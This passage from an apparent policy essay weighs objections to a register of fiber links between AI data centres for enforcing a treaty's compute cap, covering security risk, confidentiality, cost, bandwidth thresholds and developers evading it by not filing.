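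The first objection concerns security, because long-distance cables are critical infrastructure. The Internet Hall of Fame's *113,000 Miles of Cable Power the U.S. Internet* (2016) notes that no comprehensive public map of them existed before Durairajan and colleagues made one. Their study also identifies conduits that many carriers share, which is useful to both engineers and saboteurs. Yet they worked from public documents and made the map available through a US Department of Homeland Security portal. A register for AI sites could reveal much less, because inspectors enforcing a compute cap need to know which sites a link joins, but not which road it follows.

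Confidential entries would reduce the risk further, but they would exclude the kind of outsider who mapped the trading networks. Because applicants for the shortwave licenses could withhold details, it took five years and a petition by the firms themselves to confirm who was behind some of the names. One compromise would be to publish the sites and companies and show the capacity only to inspectors.

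The register's cost depends mostly on which connections it has to include. Nobody seems to have published an estimate, but the register need not be large. If 1,000 AI sites had 20 outside connections each (again, invented figures), it would have 20,000 entries, less than a tenth of the number of call signs in Radyn's search tool for US microwave licenses. Site operators already know what they lease, but checking their entries would require visits, so it would cost more than collecting them.

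The threshold is harder to choose, because training can also run over connections with much less capacity than dark fiber. A pair of strands with the equipment that Epoch AI assumes can carry about 2,000 times the draft treaty's 25 gigabits per second, so any dark fiber leaving an AI site should qualify. But in the trillion-parameter example, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 33 gigabits per second, only slightly above the treaty's limit, and Covenant's settings needed 1.5. A threshold low enough to catch both would include ordinary business connections at many companies, unless the duty applied only to AI sites.

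The most serious objection is that a developer who wants to cheat won't file. An accurate entry protects a radio operator from interference, but it gives a fiber user no such benefit, and a fiber link works just as well with a false entry or none. Honest filing would therefore depend on penalties and a real chance of discovery through inspections, carriers' records or insiders. A register also can't show what a declared link carries. A developer could register a link for backups or customer traffic and then use it for training, and inspectors would have to examine the work at both sites to find out.
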